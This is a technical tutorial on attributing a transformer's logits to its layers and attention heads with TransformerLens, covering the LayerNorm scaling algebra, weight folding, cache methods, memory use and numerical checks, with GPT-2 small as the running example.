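# Attributing a transformer's logits to its layers and attention heads with TransformerLens

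## What the residual stream is and how logits are read from it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and these scores determine the probability of each continuation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms a trained network has learned, often start from one such score and try to find which parts of the network produced it. In a transformer, they can split the score into contributions from each part because the last steps of the computation are almost entirely addition. TransformerLens, a Python library for this kind of research, has methods that do this. The methods are easy to call, but their output is fairly easy to misread, and using and interpreting them both depend on one short piece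 of algebra.

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words when the words are common and pieces of words when they are rarer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in the text, it outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that comes with TransformerLens, has a test sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35, which correspond to probabilities of 70% and 4.5%.

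### The stream as a running sum

Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as the sum of the token's embedding, which is a learned vector that stands for the token, and another learned vector for the token's position in the text. Twelve blocks follow, each consisting of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Every layer computes a vector from the current state of the stream and adds it to the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In GPT-2 small, the final state is a sum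 of 26 vectors, two from the embeddings and 24 from the layers.

Anything that adds a vector to the stream is a component, and one can go below the level of layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and it consists of heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, that work side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as

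Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, which may be i itself or any earlier position. The attention weights aᵢⱼ, which sum to one, determine how much the head takes from each position, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it takes and where in the stream it puts the result. Most code instead concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers, so the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, plus a bias vector where the model has one. An MLP's output can be split in much the same way, because each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

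A head's attention weights and a neuron's activation depend nonlinearly on what the earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Once the model has run on a prompt, however, all the vectors written to the stream are fixed, and the stream is their sum.

### From the stream to a logit

Two operations separate the final stream from the logits. LayerNorm, short for layer normalisation, comes first:

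LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ and β are learned weights and biases. The unembedding multiplies the result by a matrix W_U, which has one column per token, and adds a bias b_U. So a token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's column, plus the token's bias. The column for token t is its token direction, u(t).

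Now write the final stream as a sum of components, x = c₁ + … + cₙ. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so centring the whole sum gives the same vector as centring each component and then adding. The learned γ and β are constants that act just before a fixed matrix, and one can fold them into W_U and b_U in advance without changing any logit. What remains is the division by σ(x), and here linearity fails, since the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. In any one run, though, at any one position, σ(x) is a single number. Call it s. Dividing a sum by s is the same as dividing every term by s, and therefore

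logit(t) = Σᵢ (c̄ᵢ · u(t)) / s + b_U(t)

where c̄ᵢ is component i after centring. Each term of the sum is that component's share of the logit. Elhage and colleagues give essentially this argument in an appendix: apart from the scaling, LayerNorm is a fixed affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

The shares describe a single finished run exactly, even though the TransformerLens notebook calls LayerNorm "approximately a linear map". They are approximate when used to predict what would happen if a component were missing, because s would then change as well.

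A toy model with a four-number stream and two components illustrates the arithmetic. Let the components be a = (3, 1, −1, −3) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1), let the token direction be (1, 0, 0, −1), and set the bias to zero. Both components already have mean zero. Their sum is (4, 0, 0, −4), and its standard deviation is √((16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4) = √8 ≈ 2.828.

| | Dot product with the token direction | Divided by s = 2.828 | Divided by its own standard deviation |
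|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2.121 | 2.683 |
| b | 2 | 0.707 | 2.000 |
| Total | 8 | 2.828 | 4.683 |

The logit is 8/2.828 ≈ 2.828, which is the sum of the shares 2.121 and 0.707. The last column shows the scores from running LayerNorm on each component separately. The standard deviation of a is √5 ≈ 2.236 and that of b is 1, so the scores become 2.683 and 2.000, and their total of 4.683 is well above the logit. The proportions are also wrong. Component b contributes a third as much as a, but separate normalisation scales both vectors to the same length, which makes b look three quarters as important.

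Many newer models, including Llama 2, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The identity still holds with cᵢ in place of c̄ᵢ. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state it in that form and use it as a check on two models of three to four billion parameters, which label sentences after seeing a dozen examples. They score each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The summed contributions match the margin the model computes with a mean error of 0.045 nats in one model and 0.048 in the other (a nat is the unit of log-probability with base e). In Qwen3-4B, where the average margin is 0.68, attention layers 30 to 35 contribute 0.66, layers 21 to 29 contribute 0.14, and the late MLPs contribute −0.11. Gao and Gao call the decomposition an "accounting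 identity". A correct total suggests that the code is right, but it is not evidence that the named parts would be enough to do the task.

Published formulas often omit LayerNorm. Ferrando and colleagues leave it out when they write the logits as a sum, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explicitly omits it. Omitting s doesn't change how components rank at one position of one prompt, because s divides them all equally, but it matters for comparisons across prompts or positions, where s differs. Omitting γ is worse because γ scales some coordinates more than others, so the token directions are wrong without it.

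### Reading the stream early and dividing it up

There are two ways to use this sum. The first is to stop partway, say after layer 6, and apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the unfinished stream. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and named it the logit lens. The second, direct logit attribution, takes the finished stream and scores each component by its own term in the sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution as finding the components that write the answer, and the lens as finding only the point at which the answer becomes visible.

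In the toy model, if a is added first, the residual stream after a is just a. Treating that as the final state gives a logit of 2.683, which is the correct logit lens value but not a's share of the actual logit.

Lens readings can be uneven. An example on TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* reference page gives a very small model the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and tracks the rank of "road" from layer to layer, omitting b_U. The rank starts at 4,442, improves to 78 two readings before the last, worsens to 387, and ends at 6. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They also warn of drift, where a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths.

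Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens. Elhage and colleagues accepted nostalgebraist's observation about the residual stream but decided that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". The stream is a sum of what many heads and neurons write, so they preferred to connect each of these to the logits directly. For one head in a two-layer model, they showed a "logit effect" on passages from *Harry Potter*. They calculated it by multiplying the head's result by its output matrix and by the unembedding, then taking the entry for the next token in the text. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its contribution can also be divided by position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) does this by splitting each head's contribution according to the token the information came from.

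In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about the milk, in which the model has to name the person who is not the giver. They found the important heads with a different method, path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt and measures the effect along chosen routes through the model. They then checked what a head was writing by taking the dot product of its output with the direction of a name. They acknowledge in a footnote that these products lack the proper scaling for the final LayerNorm. The corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar correlations.

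### Why a difference of logits

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component can therefore have a large share in the logit of "Mary" merely because it raises all 50,257 logits together, which has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the logit of a chosen wrong token removes any such constant, and what is left has a direct meaning, since

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

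For the milk sentence, the logit difference is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, and e to the power 2.74 is about 15, the ratio of the two probabilities (70% and 4.5%). The identity also holds for this difference, with u(Mary) − u(John) as the direction. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0, −1) could be the difference between the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) without changing any number in the table.

The subtraction also removes the effect of components that favour names in general, because they raise both the "Mary" and "John" logits. GPT-2 small still has to choose a name over other words to complete the sentence correctly, and "the" is its second choice, slightly ahead of "John". Whether removing this effect is useful depends on what one wants to study. The TransformerLens reference page warns that choosing the tokens is "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's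 effect on all tokens. A positive score does not show whether the component raised "Mary" or lowered "John".

The bias b_U does not cancel in the logit difference, because it has a separate value for each token. In GPT-2 small, the part of it that comes from the final LayerNorm raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". The notebook uses every prompt twice, with the names exchanged, so that the bias averages out. Over its eight prompts the mean logit difference is 3.552, and projecting the final stream onto the difference directions gives the same value. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

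### The library and its cache

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, out of frustration with the open-source tools he found; Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it. It loads more than 9,000 open models, and since version 3.0 it leaves their weights unfolded unless the user asks otherwise. The call `logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)` runs the model once and returns the logits together with an ActivationCache, an object that holds the intermediate values of that run, including the scale s. Five of its methods cover the steps above:

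- `decompose_resid` returns a residual stack, a tensor with one vector for each embedding, attention layer and MLP.
- `accumulated_resid` returns the successive states of the stream, the raw material of the logit lens.
- `stack_head_results` returns one vector per attention head.
- `apply_ln_to_stack` returns a stack after LayerNorm's scaling, with the scale from the actual run.
- `logit_attrs` returns the scores of a stack's vectors for a token, or for the difference between two tokens.

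On the notebook's eight prompts, the lens does not separate the right name from the wrong one until layer 7. The separation jumps at the attention layer of block 9 (counting from zero) and then declines. Attribution by layer explains the decline, since the attention layers of blocks 10 and 11 have negative scores. Attribution by head traces these effects to a few of the model's 144 heads. Heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 push strongly towards the right name, while head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 push against it. Wang and colleagues had already found the same four heads, along with one more in layer 10, using path patching. The notebook was written to reproduce their result, so this is not an independent discovery, but it took only a single forward pass and some dot products.

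## Loading the model and splitting the residual stream

The scores depend on which loader one uses, and version 3.0 of the library introduced a new one. The older loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, copied the model into the library's own transformer implementation and rewrote its weights into a form suited to this kind of analysis. The newer one, `TransformerBridge`, wraps the original Hugging Face implementation and leaves the weights unchanged. Larson (2026) announced the release in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026 and recommended the bridge for all new work. The old design required reimplementing every new architecture inside the library, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. Old code keeps running throughout version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version.

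Anyone who wants attributions from a bridge has to ask for the old processing:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
```

Without the `enable_compatibility_mode` line, the code still produces scores and raises no error, but the scores are "different (wrong)" according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, because the analysis requires LayerNorm's learned weights to be folded into the next layer first.

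### What the processing changes

That move is weight folding. Suppose a LayerNorm has weights w and biases b_ln, and the linear layer after it has a matrix W and a bias b. Write x̂ for the vector after centring and division by its standard deviation. The two steps together compute

(x̂ ⊙ w + b_ln) W + b = x̂ (w[:, None] * W) + (b + b_ln @ W)

so a single linear layer can do the work of both:

W_eff = w[:, None] * W
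b_eff = b + b_ln @ W

The expression `w[:, None] * W` multiplies each row of `W` by the matching entry of `w`. After folding, the LayerNorm only centres its input and divides it by its standard deviation. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so `b_U` after folding is `b_ln @ W_U`, which gives "John" its head start.

The processing also centres two sets of weights. The first set writes to the residual stream, and after centring, every vector that a component writes has mean zero. In a LayerNorm model this does not change the predictions, because every layer that reads the stream first subtracts the mean. It does not change the attribution scores either, because the formula for a component's share already centres the component. Centring these weights mainly makes the lengths of residual vectors easier to interpret.

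Centring the unembedding subtracts the average token direction, m, from every token direction, which changes a component's score for token t from c̄ᵢ · u(t) / s to c̄ᵢ · (u(t) − m) / s. Each component's scores shift by the same amount for every token, so logit differences don't change. But the shift differs between components, so it can change which component ranks first for "Mary". For example, if a component raises the logit for "Mary" by 5 and the average token's logit by 4, its score for "Mary" falls from 5 to 1.

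A fourth change, which matters only for heads, moves the constant bias in each head's value vectors into the attention layer's output bias, b_O. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output regardless of the prompt or where the head attends. Moving it removes that vector from the head's output but leaves the layer's total unchanged, so head scores from processed and unprocessed weights can differ even when the layer scores match.

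The TransformerLens migration guide lists the switches for these steps. They used to be arguments of the load call and now belong to `enable_compatibility_mode`, where all four are on by default. Passing `no_processing=True` turns them all off and adds only the older names for cached activations, so it is no use for attribution. Centring the unembedding makes the logits differ from Hugging Face's by a constant at each position. According to TransformerLens, the top prediction and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, so comparing the loss on a prompt before and after calling `enable_compatibility_mode` is a quick check that the processing worked.

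The call should run only once per loaded model, because it overwrites the weights in place and a second call repeats the centring subtractions. Recovering the raw weights requires reloading the model. Notebook cells are easy to rerun by accident, so the call is safest in the same cell as `boot_transformers`, where a rerun starts from fresh weights.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, and a small rounding error can change which MLPs a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of Mixtral, one such model, had errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It suggests either skipping the weight processing or raising the precision. Raising the precision is better for attribution.

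The documentation is less clear about how much of ActivationCache works on a bridge. The source code of June 2026, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), has comments that contradict each other. The class description warns that the cache "will not work with other models" than HookedTransformer, and according to a comment in the constructor, bridge users read only the stored activations. But the description of `compute_head_results`, the method behind the per-head split, explicitly includes the bridge, and the code has a special case for it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* also lists the properties and methods that the cache calls on the model, including `W_O`, `accumulated_bias` and `tokens_to_residual_directions`. The warnings are probably left over from before the bridge existed. Still, general support for an architecture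 doesn't guarantee that its cached vectors add up, which can be checked with a few lines of code.

### Splitting by layer

`cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)` returns a residual stack and a list of labels. For GPT-2 small, the stack has shape [26, batch, position, 768]. Its 26 rows are in the order the model adds them: `embed`, `pos_embed`, `0_attn_out`, `0_mlp_out`, `1_attn_out` and so on up to `11_mlp_out`. The phrase "accumulated residual streams" in the method's description is a mistake; it describes the output of `accumulated_resid`. The attention and MLP rows already include their layers' biases, so the 26 rows sum to the full final residual stream.

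The `layer` argument is the block whose input is to be decomposed. With `layer=6`, the stack has 14 rows: the two embeddings and the attention and MLP outputs of blocks 0 to 5. With `layer=0`, it has only the embeddings. The values `None`, `-1` and `12` all give the complete stream. `-1` is easy to misread because in a direct lookup such as `cache["attn_out", -1]` it means the last block, block 11.

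An MLP normally reads the stream after the attention layer of its own block has written to it. Setting `mlp_input=True` adds that layer's output as one more row, so `layer=6, mlp_input=True` splits what the MLP of block 6 reads. The flag requires an explicit `layer`. Without one, the code tries to access the attention output of block 12, which does not exist, and stops with an error.

`mode` can be `"all"`, `"attn"` or `"mlp"`. `"attn"` is documented as returning only the attention components, but every mode also includes the embeddings unless one passes `incl_embeds=False`. In an example in TransformerLens, a model with eight blocks returns ten rows in `"attn"` mode. Treating row 0 as the first attention layer would be off by two, so it's safer to find rows by label.

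`pos_slice=-1` keeps only the last token position, usually the one of interest, and drops the position axis, so the result has shape `[26, batch, 768]`. The scoring step must then use the same `pos_slice`.

### Splitting by head

`stack_head_results` does the same for attention heads. The cache holds each head's attention-weighted average of value vectors under the name z, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The method multiplies z by the head's 64 × 768 slice of the output matrix W_O:

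result(l, h) = z(l, h) @ W_O[l, h]

The rows are ordered by layer, then by head, with labels from `L0H0` to `L11H11`, so head h of layer l is row 12l + h. For example, L9H6, one of the heads that push towards the right name, is row 114. As with `decompose_resid`, `layer=6` stops after block 5.

These 144 rows leave out the MLPs, the embeddings and the attention biases, so they do not sum to the residual stream. With `incl_remainder=True`, the method appends a row labelled `remainder` that holds the sum of these missing terms. The code computes this row by subtracting the heads from the cached stream. The 145 rows therefore sum to the stream even if the head vectors are wrong, so that sum cannot be used to check the heads.

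Requesting a remainder with `layer=0` returns the final residual stream instead of the embeddings, without raising an error. The code looks up the output of block −1, which the cache resolves to the last block. The documented range for `layer` starts at 1.

`get_full_resid_decomposition` goes further and gives every neuron its own row, with the biases collected in a row of their own. Its order is different from that of `decompose_resid`: first all the heads, then the neurons, then `embed`, `pos_embed` and `bias`. With `expand_neurons=False` it returns whole MLP layers in place of neurons. For GPT-2 small, with its 3,072 neurons per layer and processed weights, the options are:

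| Call | Rows | Where the biases are |
|---|---|---|
| `decompose_resid()` | 26 | in the attention and MLP rows |
| `stack_head_results()` | 144 | missing |
| `stack_head_results(incl_remainder=True)` | 145 | in the remainder |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition(expand_neurons=False)` | 159 | attention biases in `bias`, MLP biases in the MLP rows |
| `get_full_resid_decomposition()` | 37,011 | in `bias` |

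### Memory

Splitting by layer is cheap because the run has already stored every vector that it needs. Splitting by head can exhaust a GPU even with a small model, and the cause is one line in `compute_head_results`. Instead of a matrix product, the code multiplies z and W_O entry by entry and only afterwards sums over the 64 dimensions of the head. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens in 32-bit precision, the intermediate tensor takes up

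1,024 × 12 × 64 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 2.4 GB

in each layer. The library handles the layers one after the other, so it can free this memory in between, but it keeps the head results of all twelve, which come to about 450 MB. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of prompts in the batch. Stacking the results then makes another copy.

Passing `pos_slice=-1` shrinks only that copy. The method computes the results for every position first and slices them later, so the 2.4 GB peak remains. When only the last position matters, it is easy to do the multiplication by hand:

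```python
z = cache["z", l, "attn"][:, -1]       # [batch, head, d_head]
W_O = model.blocks[l].attn.W_O         # [head, d_head, d_model]
heads = torch.einsum("bhd,hdm->bhm", z, W_O)
```

This gives the same vectors for layer l and needs almost no memory. Moving the cache to the CPU also works if you move the model there too.

`compute_head_results` normally stores the head results in the cache, so a second call only logs a harmless warning. But it checks for results with four axes, and after `remove_batch_dim()` they have only three, so every call computes them again and reaches the same peak. The method checks for four axes because, on a bridge, the name `attn.hook_result` can refer to the output of the whole attention layer, as TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* documents. It deletes such entries before storing its own. Code that reads `cache["result", l, "attn"]` without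 calling the method first may therefore get the output of a whole layer instead of the results for each head.

Neurons take far more memory. All 37,011 rows take up about 114 MB at a single position and would need about 116 GB at 1,024 positions. Here `pos_slice` does help, because the code slices the neuron activations before it expands them. The `project_output_onto` argument helps more. It takes a direction, such as u(Mary) − u(John), and multiplies the MLP's output weights by it before the expansion, so each neuron needs one number per position instead of 768.

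### Checking that the pieces add up

The rows of a complete split must sum to the stream that the model actually computed, and the cache holds both:

```python
stack, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
stream = cache["resid_post", model.cfg.n_layers - 1]
print((stack.sum(dim=0) - stream).abs().max(), stream.abs().max())
```

The first number should be only rounding error, much smaller than the second. For a partial split with `layer=6`, the correct comparison is with `cache["resid_pre", 6]`, or with `cache["resid_mid", 6]` if `mlp_input=True`.

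Heads need a separate check because of how the library defines the remainder. In each layer, the heads and the output bias should add up to the attention output:

```python
cache.compute_head_results()
for l in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    total = cache["result", l, "attn"].sum(dim=-2) + model.b_O[l]
    print(l, (total - cache["attn_out", l]).abs().max())
```

Neither check can detect a missing call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, because the residual stream is the sum of its components whether the weights are raw or processed. Raw weights cause errors later, in the dot products between the component vectors and the token directions.

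### Architectures that behave differently

Some models fail the first check because they put a normalisation step between a layer and the stream. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each layer, while OLMo 2 normalises only the output, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*. In both models, the normalised output is added to the stream, but `attn_out` on a bridge refers by default to the output before normalisation. The code that adapts a model to the bridge can redirect `attn_out`, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* uses this case as its example of a redirect. If the sum fails on OLMo 2, the vectors to stack are `blocks.{l}.ln1.hook_out` and `blocks.{l}.ln2.hook_out`, because `ln1` and `ln2` in this model are the norms after attention and after the MLP.

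The redirect repairs the layer rows but not the head rows, since `stack_head_results` always multiplies z by W_O and stops there. Suppose the attention output at some position has a root mean square of r and the norm after it has weights w. The head's real contribution to the stream is then

(z(l, h) @ W_O[l, h]) ⊙ w / r

If r is 8 and the weights are all 1, the head rows are eight times too large. The factor differs between layers, so the ranking of heads across layers is also unreliable, and a remainder row would absorb the whole discrepancy. The second check detects this error when `attn_out` points to the normalised output. When `attn_out` points to the output before the norm, the heads pass the second check and only the first fails, so both checks are useful.

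Folding is also a problem in these models because it needs a norm directly before a linear layer, and the norms inside OLMo 2's blocks come directly before an addition. The bridge's adapter for OLMo 2 is marked as not supporting folding, so the final norm may keep its learned weights even in compatibility mode. If it does, one has to multiply those weights into the token directions by hand.

In GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi and several other families, attention and the MLP run in parallel. Both read the residual stream at the start of the block, and the block then adds both outputs to it. The stream is still the sum of its components and `decompose_resid` returns the usual rows, but there is no intermediate state between the two layers, so `resid_mid` is missing from the cache. `mlp_input=True` is misleading for these models because it raises no error but adds the same block's attention output,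 which the MLP doesn't receive.

In a model that uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, the residual stream is still a sum of the components' outputs. But centring the weights that write to the residual stream would change the model's predictions, because no later step discards the mean. This is another reason to compare the loss before and after processing.

Most newer models also have no position embedding in the stream. They rotate the queries and keys inside attention instead, so a correct stack has an `embed` row and no `pos_embed` row. On a bridge, however, when a model has no ordinary position embedding, `hook_pos_embed` falls back to the output of the rotary module, which never enters the stream. If this output is in the cache, `decompose_resid` will try to stack it and will probably fail because the shapes don't match. Passing `incl_embeds=False` and adding `cache["hook_embed"]`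 as a row by hand avoids the problem.

Hybrid models replace attention in some blocks with another kind of layer, such as a state-space layer, but `decompose_resid` looks for an attention output in every block. `model.layer_types()` lists what each block contains. A few models have more than one residual stream. The AltUp design, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* covers, carries several streams in parallel and presents only the active one under the usual names, so the layer outputs may not account for everything in that stream.

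## Applying LayerNorm and turning the pieces into logit scores

The rows of a residual stack are raw vectors. The final LayerNorm's scaling and a dot product with a token direction turn them into contributions to a logit. `apply_ln_to_stack` does only the scaling, while `logit_attrs` does both, so most code needs only `logit_attrs`. The arguments of the two methods have to agree, but the code rarely checks that they do.

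### Scaling a stack

`apply_ln_to_stack` treats the stack as the input to the norm selected by the `layer` argument. It subtracts each vector's mean if the model uses LayerNorm and skips this step if the model uses RMSNorm. It then divides each vector by the divisor that the selected norm used for the same prompt and position in the forward pass. These divisors are cached as a scale tensor of shape `[batch, position, 1]`. The method uses the cached values because the scale depends on the whole stream, so running a fresh LayerNorm on each component would be wrong, as the two-vector example showed.

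Logit scores need the final norm, which is selected by setting `layer` to `None`, `-1` or the number of layers. Any other layer number selects the norm before that block's attention layer, or the one before its MLP if `mlp_input=True`. These earlier norms are useful for studying the input to a middle layer, but multiplying the result by a token direction gives scores with the wrong divisor. `decompose_resid(layer=6, apply_ln=True)` has the same problem because it also uses its `layer` value to choose the norm. `logit_attrs` always uses the final norm, so it gives correct scores for the rows of a raw stack even if the stack stops at block 5.

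The method applies `pos_slice` only to the scale, so the caller needs to have already applied it to the stack. It applies `batch_slice` to both, or only to the scale if the caller passes `has_batch_dim=False`. A stack already cut down to prompt 3 therefore needs `batch_slice=3, has_batch_dim=False`.

The cache must also contain the scale, `ln_final.hook_scale`. If you cache only some activations to save memory and leave it out, the method raises a `KeyError`.

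### From scaled vectors to scores

`logit_attrs` takes a stack, the `tokens` to score and, optionally, `incorrect_tokens`. It looks up the token directions in W_U, subtracts the incorrect one if there is one, scales the stack with `apply_ln_to_stack`, multiplies entry by entry and sums over the last axis. For component i, correct token t and wrong token t′ this gives

score(i) = (c̄ᵢ / s) · (u(t) − u(t′))

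Tokens can be strings, numbers or tensors, and `incorrect_tokens` must have the same shape as `tokens`. A string usually needs its leading space, because GPT-2 represents the name in the middle of a sentence as `" Mary"`, which is a different token from `"Mary"`.

The formula has no b_U, because the unembedding bias doesn't belong to any component. It also has no LayerNorm weights, so the method needs a folded model, but it doesn't check for one. *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge* (TravisHaa, 2026) proposed a separate attribution tool that runs only if the user has turned on compatibility mode. Its tests check that the scores of a complete stack sum to the logit difference minus (b_U(t) − b_U(t′)), which is just as useful to check with `logit_attrs`.

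```python
right = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
wrong = model.to_single_token(" John")

stack, labels = cache.decompose_resid(pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(stack, right, wrong, pos_slice=-1)   # [26, batch]

diff = logits[:, -1, right] - logits[:, -1, wrong]
bias = model.b_U[right] - model.b_U[wrong]
print((scores.sum(dim=0) + bias - diff).abs().max())
```

The result should be only rounding error. Unlike the checks on the raw vectors, this check detects unfolded weights, because it compares the scores with logits that the model computed using its LayerNorm weights. It also detects most of the mistakes below.

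### Scaling twice and misaligned axes

`logit_attrs` applies the LayerNorm scaling itself, so the stack passed to it should be raw. `decompose_resid`, `stack_head_results` and `accumulated_resid` all accept `apply_ln=True`, which returns a stack that is already scaled. If that stack is passed to `logit_attrs`, the second centring does nothing, but the second division makes every score too small by a factor of s. In the two-vector example, the logit would come out as 1 instead of 2.828. The mistake is hard to notice on a bar chart because the ranking at a single position of a single prompt doesn't change, but averages over prompts give too little weight to prompts with a large s. A stack made with `apply_ln=True` needs only a dot product with the direction to give the logit scores.

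Position slices cause a different kind of error. PyTorch stretches axes of length one to fit the other tensor, so with a single prompt a mismatch between the two `pos_slice` arguments goes through. With several prompts it usually stops the code. For GPT-2 small and prompts of 15 tokens, all scored on the same token, the results are:

| `pos_slice` for the stack | `pos_slice` in `logit_attrs` | One prompt | Eight prompts |
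|---|---|---|---|
| `-1` | `-1` | `[26, 1]`, correct | `[26, 8]`, correct |
| `-1` | none | `[26, 15]`, only the last column correct | error |
| none | `-1` | `[26, 1, 15]`, only the last position correct | error |
| none | none | `[26, 1, 15]`, correct | `[26, 8, 15]`, correct |

The second row shows the dangerous case, where the method divides the last token's vectors by the scale of each of the 15 positions. Someone who expects the second axis to be the batch will read `scores[:, 0]` as the first prompt's result, but it contains the last token's vectors divided by the first token's scale.

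When each prompt has its own answer, `tokens` is a tensor with one entry per prompt, and the directions have shape `[batch, 768]`. An unsliced stack has shape `[26, batch, position, 768]`. PyTorch aligns axes from the right, so it matches the directions' batch axis with the stack's position axis. This raises an error for eight prompts of 15 tokens, but fifteen prompts of 15 tokens run without one and give wrong scores. Position 3 of every prompt is scored against the answer to prompt 3, so at the final position only the last prompt is scored against its own answer. Slicing to one position in both calls avoids the problem. If all the positions matter, `tokens[:, None]` adds the missing axis, and `incorrect_tokens` needs the same change. `logit_attrs` also accepts tokens of shape `[batch, position]`, which can be used to score each position on its actual next token.

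### The error in the "chicken" example

The documentation's main attribution example contains an indexing mistake. It runs a TinyStories model with eight blocks on "Why did the chicken cross the", decomposes the stream in `"attn"` mode and scores the rows for " road". The scores have shape `[10, 1, 7]`, for ten components, one prompt and seven positions (the six words and the start marker that the library adds). The example then calls `torch.argmax` on the whole tensor, looks up the resulting index in the list of labels and prints `3_attn_out`.

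Without an axis, `torch.argmax` flattens the tensor and returns an index from 0 to 69. The flat index of row r at position p is 7r + p. The label `3_attn_out` is at index 5 in the list, so `argmax` returned 5, which means row 0 at position 5. The highest score in the tensor therefore belongs to the embedding of "cross", not to the attention layer of block 3. That score is also at the wrong position, because the model has to predict "road" at position 6, the final "the".

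Any index of 10 or more would have raised an error, because there are only ten labels. The example runs because its maximum happens to fall among the first ten of 70 entries, and TransformerLens still printed it in June 2026. A corrected version keeps only the final position and takes the maximum over components:

```python
stack, labels = cache.decompose_resid(
    mode="attn", incl_embeds=False, pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True
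)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(stack, " road", pos_slice=-1)   # [8, 1]
print(labels[scores[:, 0].argmax()])
```

`incl_embeds=False` leaves only the attention layers, which the example was meant to compare. `argmax` finds the largest positive score, so it misses components that strongly lower the token's logit. Sorting by absolute value finds both kinds of component.

### Intermediate states and the change in `accumulated_resid`

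`accumulated_resid` returns the successive states of the residual stream, which are running totals of the rows in `decompose_resid`. For GPT-2 small, it returns 13 states, made up of the input to each block (`0_pre` to `11_pre`) and the state after the last block (`final_post`). With `incl_mid=True` it returns 25, because it also includes the state between attention and the MLP in each block.

The meaning of `apply_ln=True` in this method has changed. The older source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 95%* divides every state by the cached scale. By June 2026, the method instead ran the model's final norm on each state separately when the target was the final layer, recomputing the scale for each one. For a smaller `layer`, it still used that layer's cached scale. The arguments are the same, so code written for the older version still runs, but it returns different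 numbers when the target is the final layer.

Both choices are reasonable, but they answer different questions. With the cached scale s, the difference between two successive states is

(x̄ₖ₊₁ − x̄ₖ) · u(t) / s

which is exactly the attribution score of whatever the model added between them. The readings add up, and a jump in the curve has the same size as the bar for that layer. With the recomputed scale, each reading is a true logit lens value. But then a layer that adds a large vector changes the divisor for everything before it as well, so a step in the curve no longer measures that layer alone. In the two-vector example, adding b raises the logit by 0.707 on the cached scale, which is b's share, and by only 0.145 on the recomputed scale.

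Without b_U, the scale does not affect the order of the tokens, because at any one state and position the two versions differ by a positive factor that is the same for all 50,257 tokens. The documentation's ranks for " road" are accordingly identical in the old and new versions, including the final rank of 6 (seventh place, since ranks count from zero). Probabilities and logit differences do change. With b_U added, the ranks also depend on the scale, because the bias stays the same size while the rest of the logit grows or shrinks.

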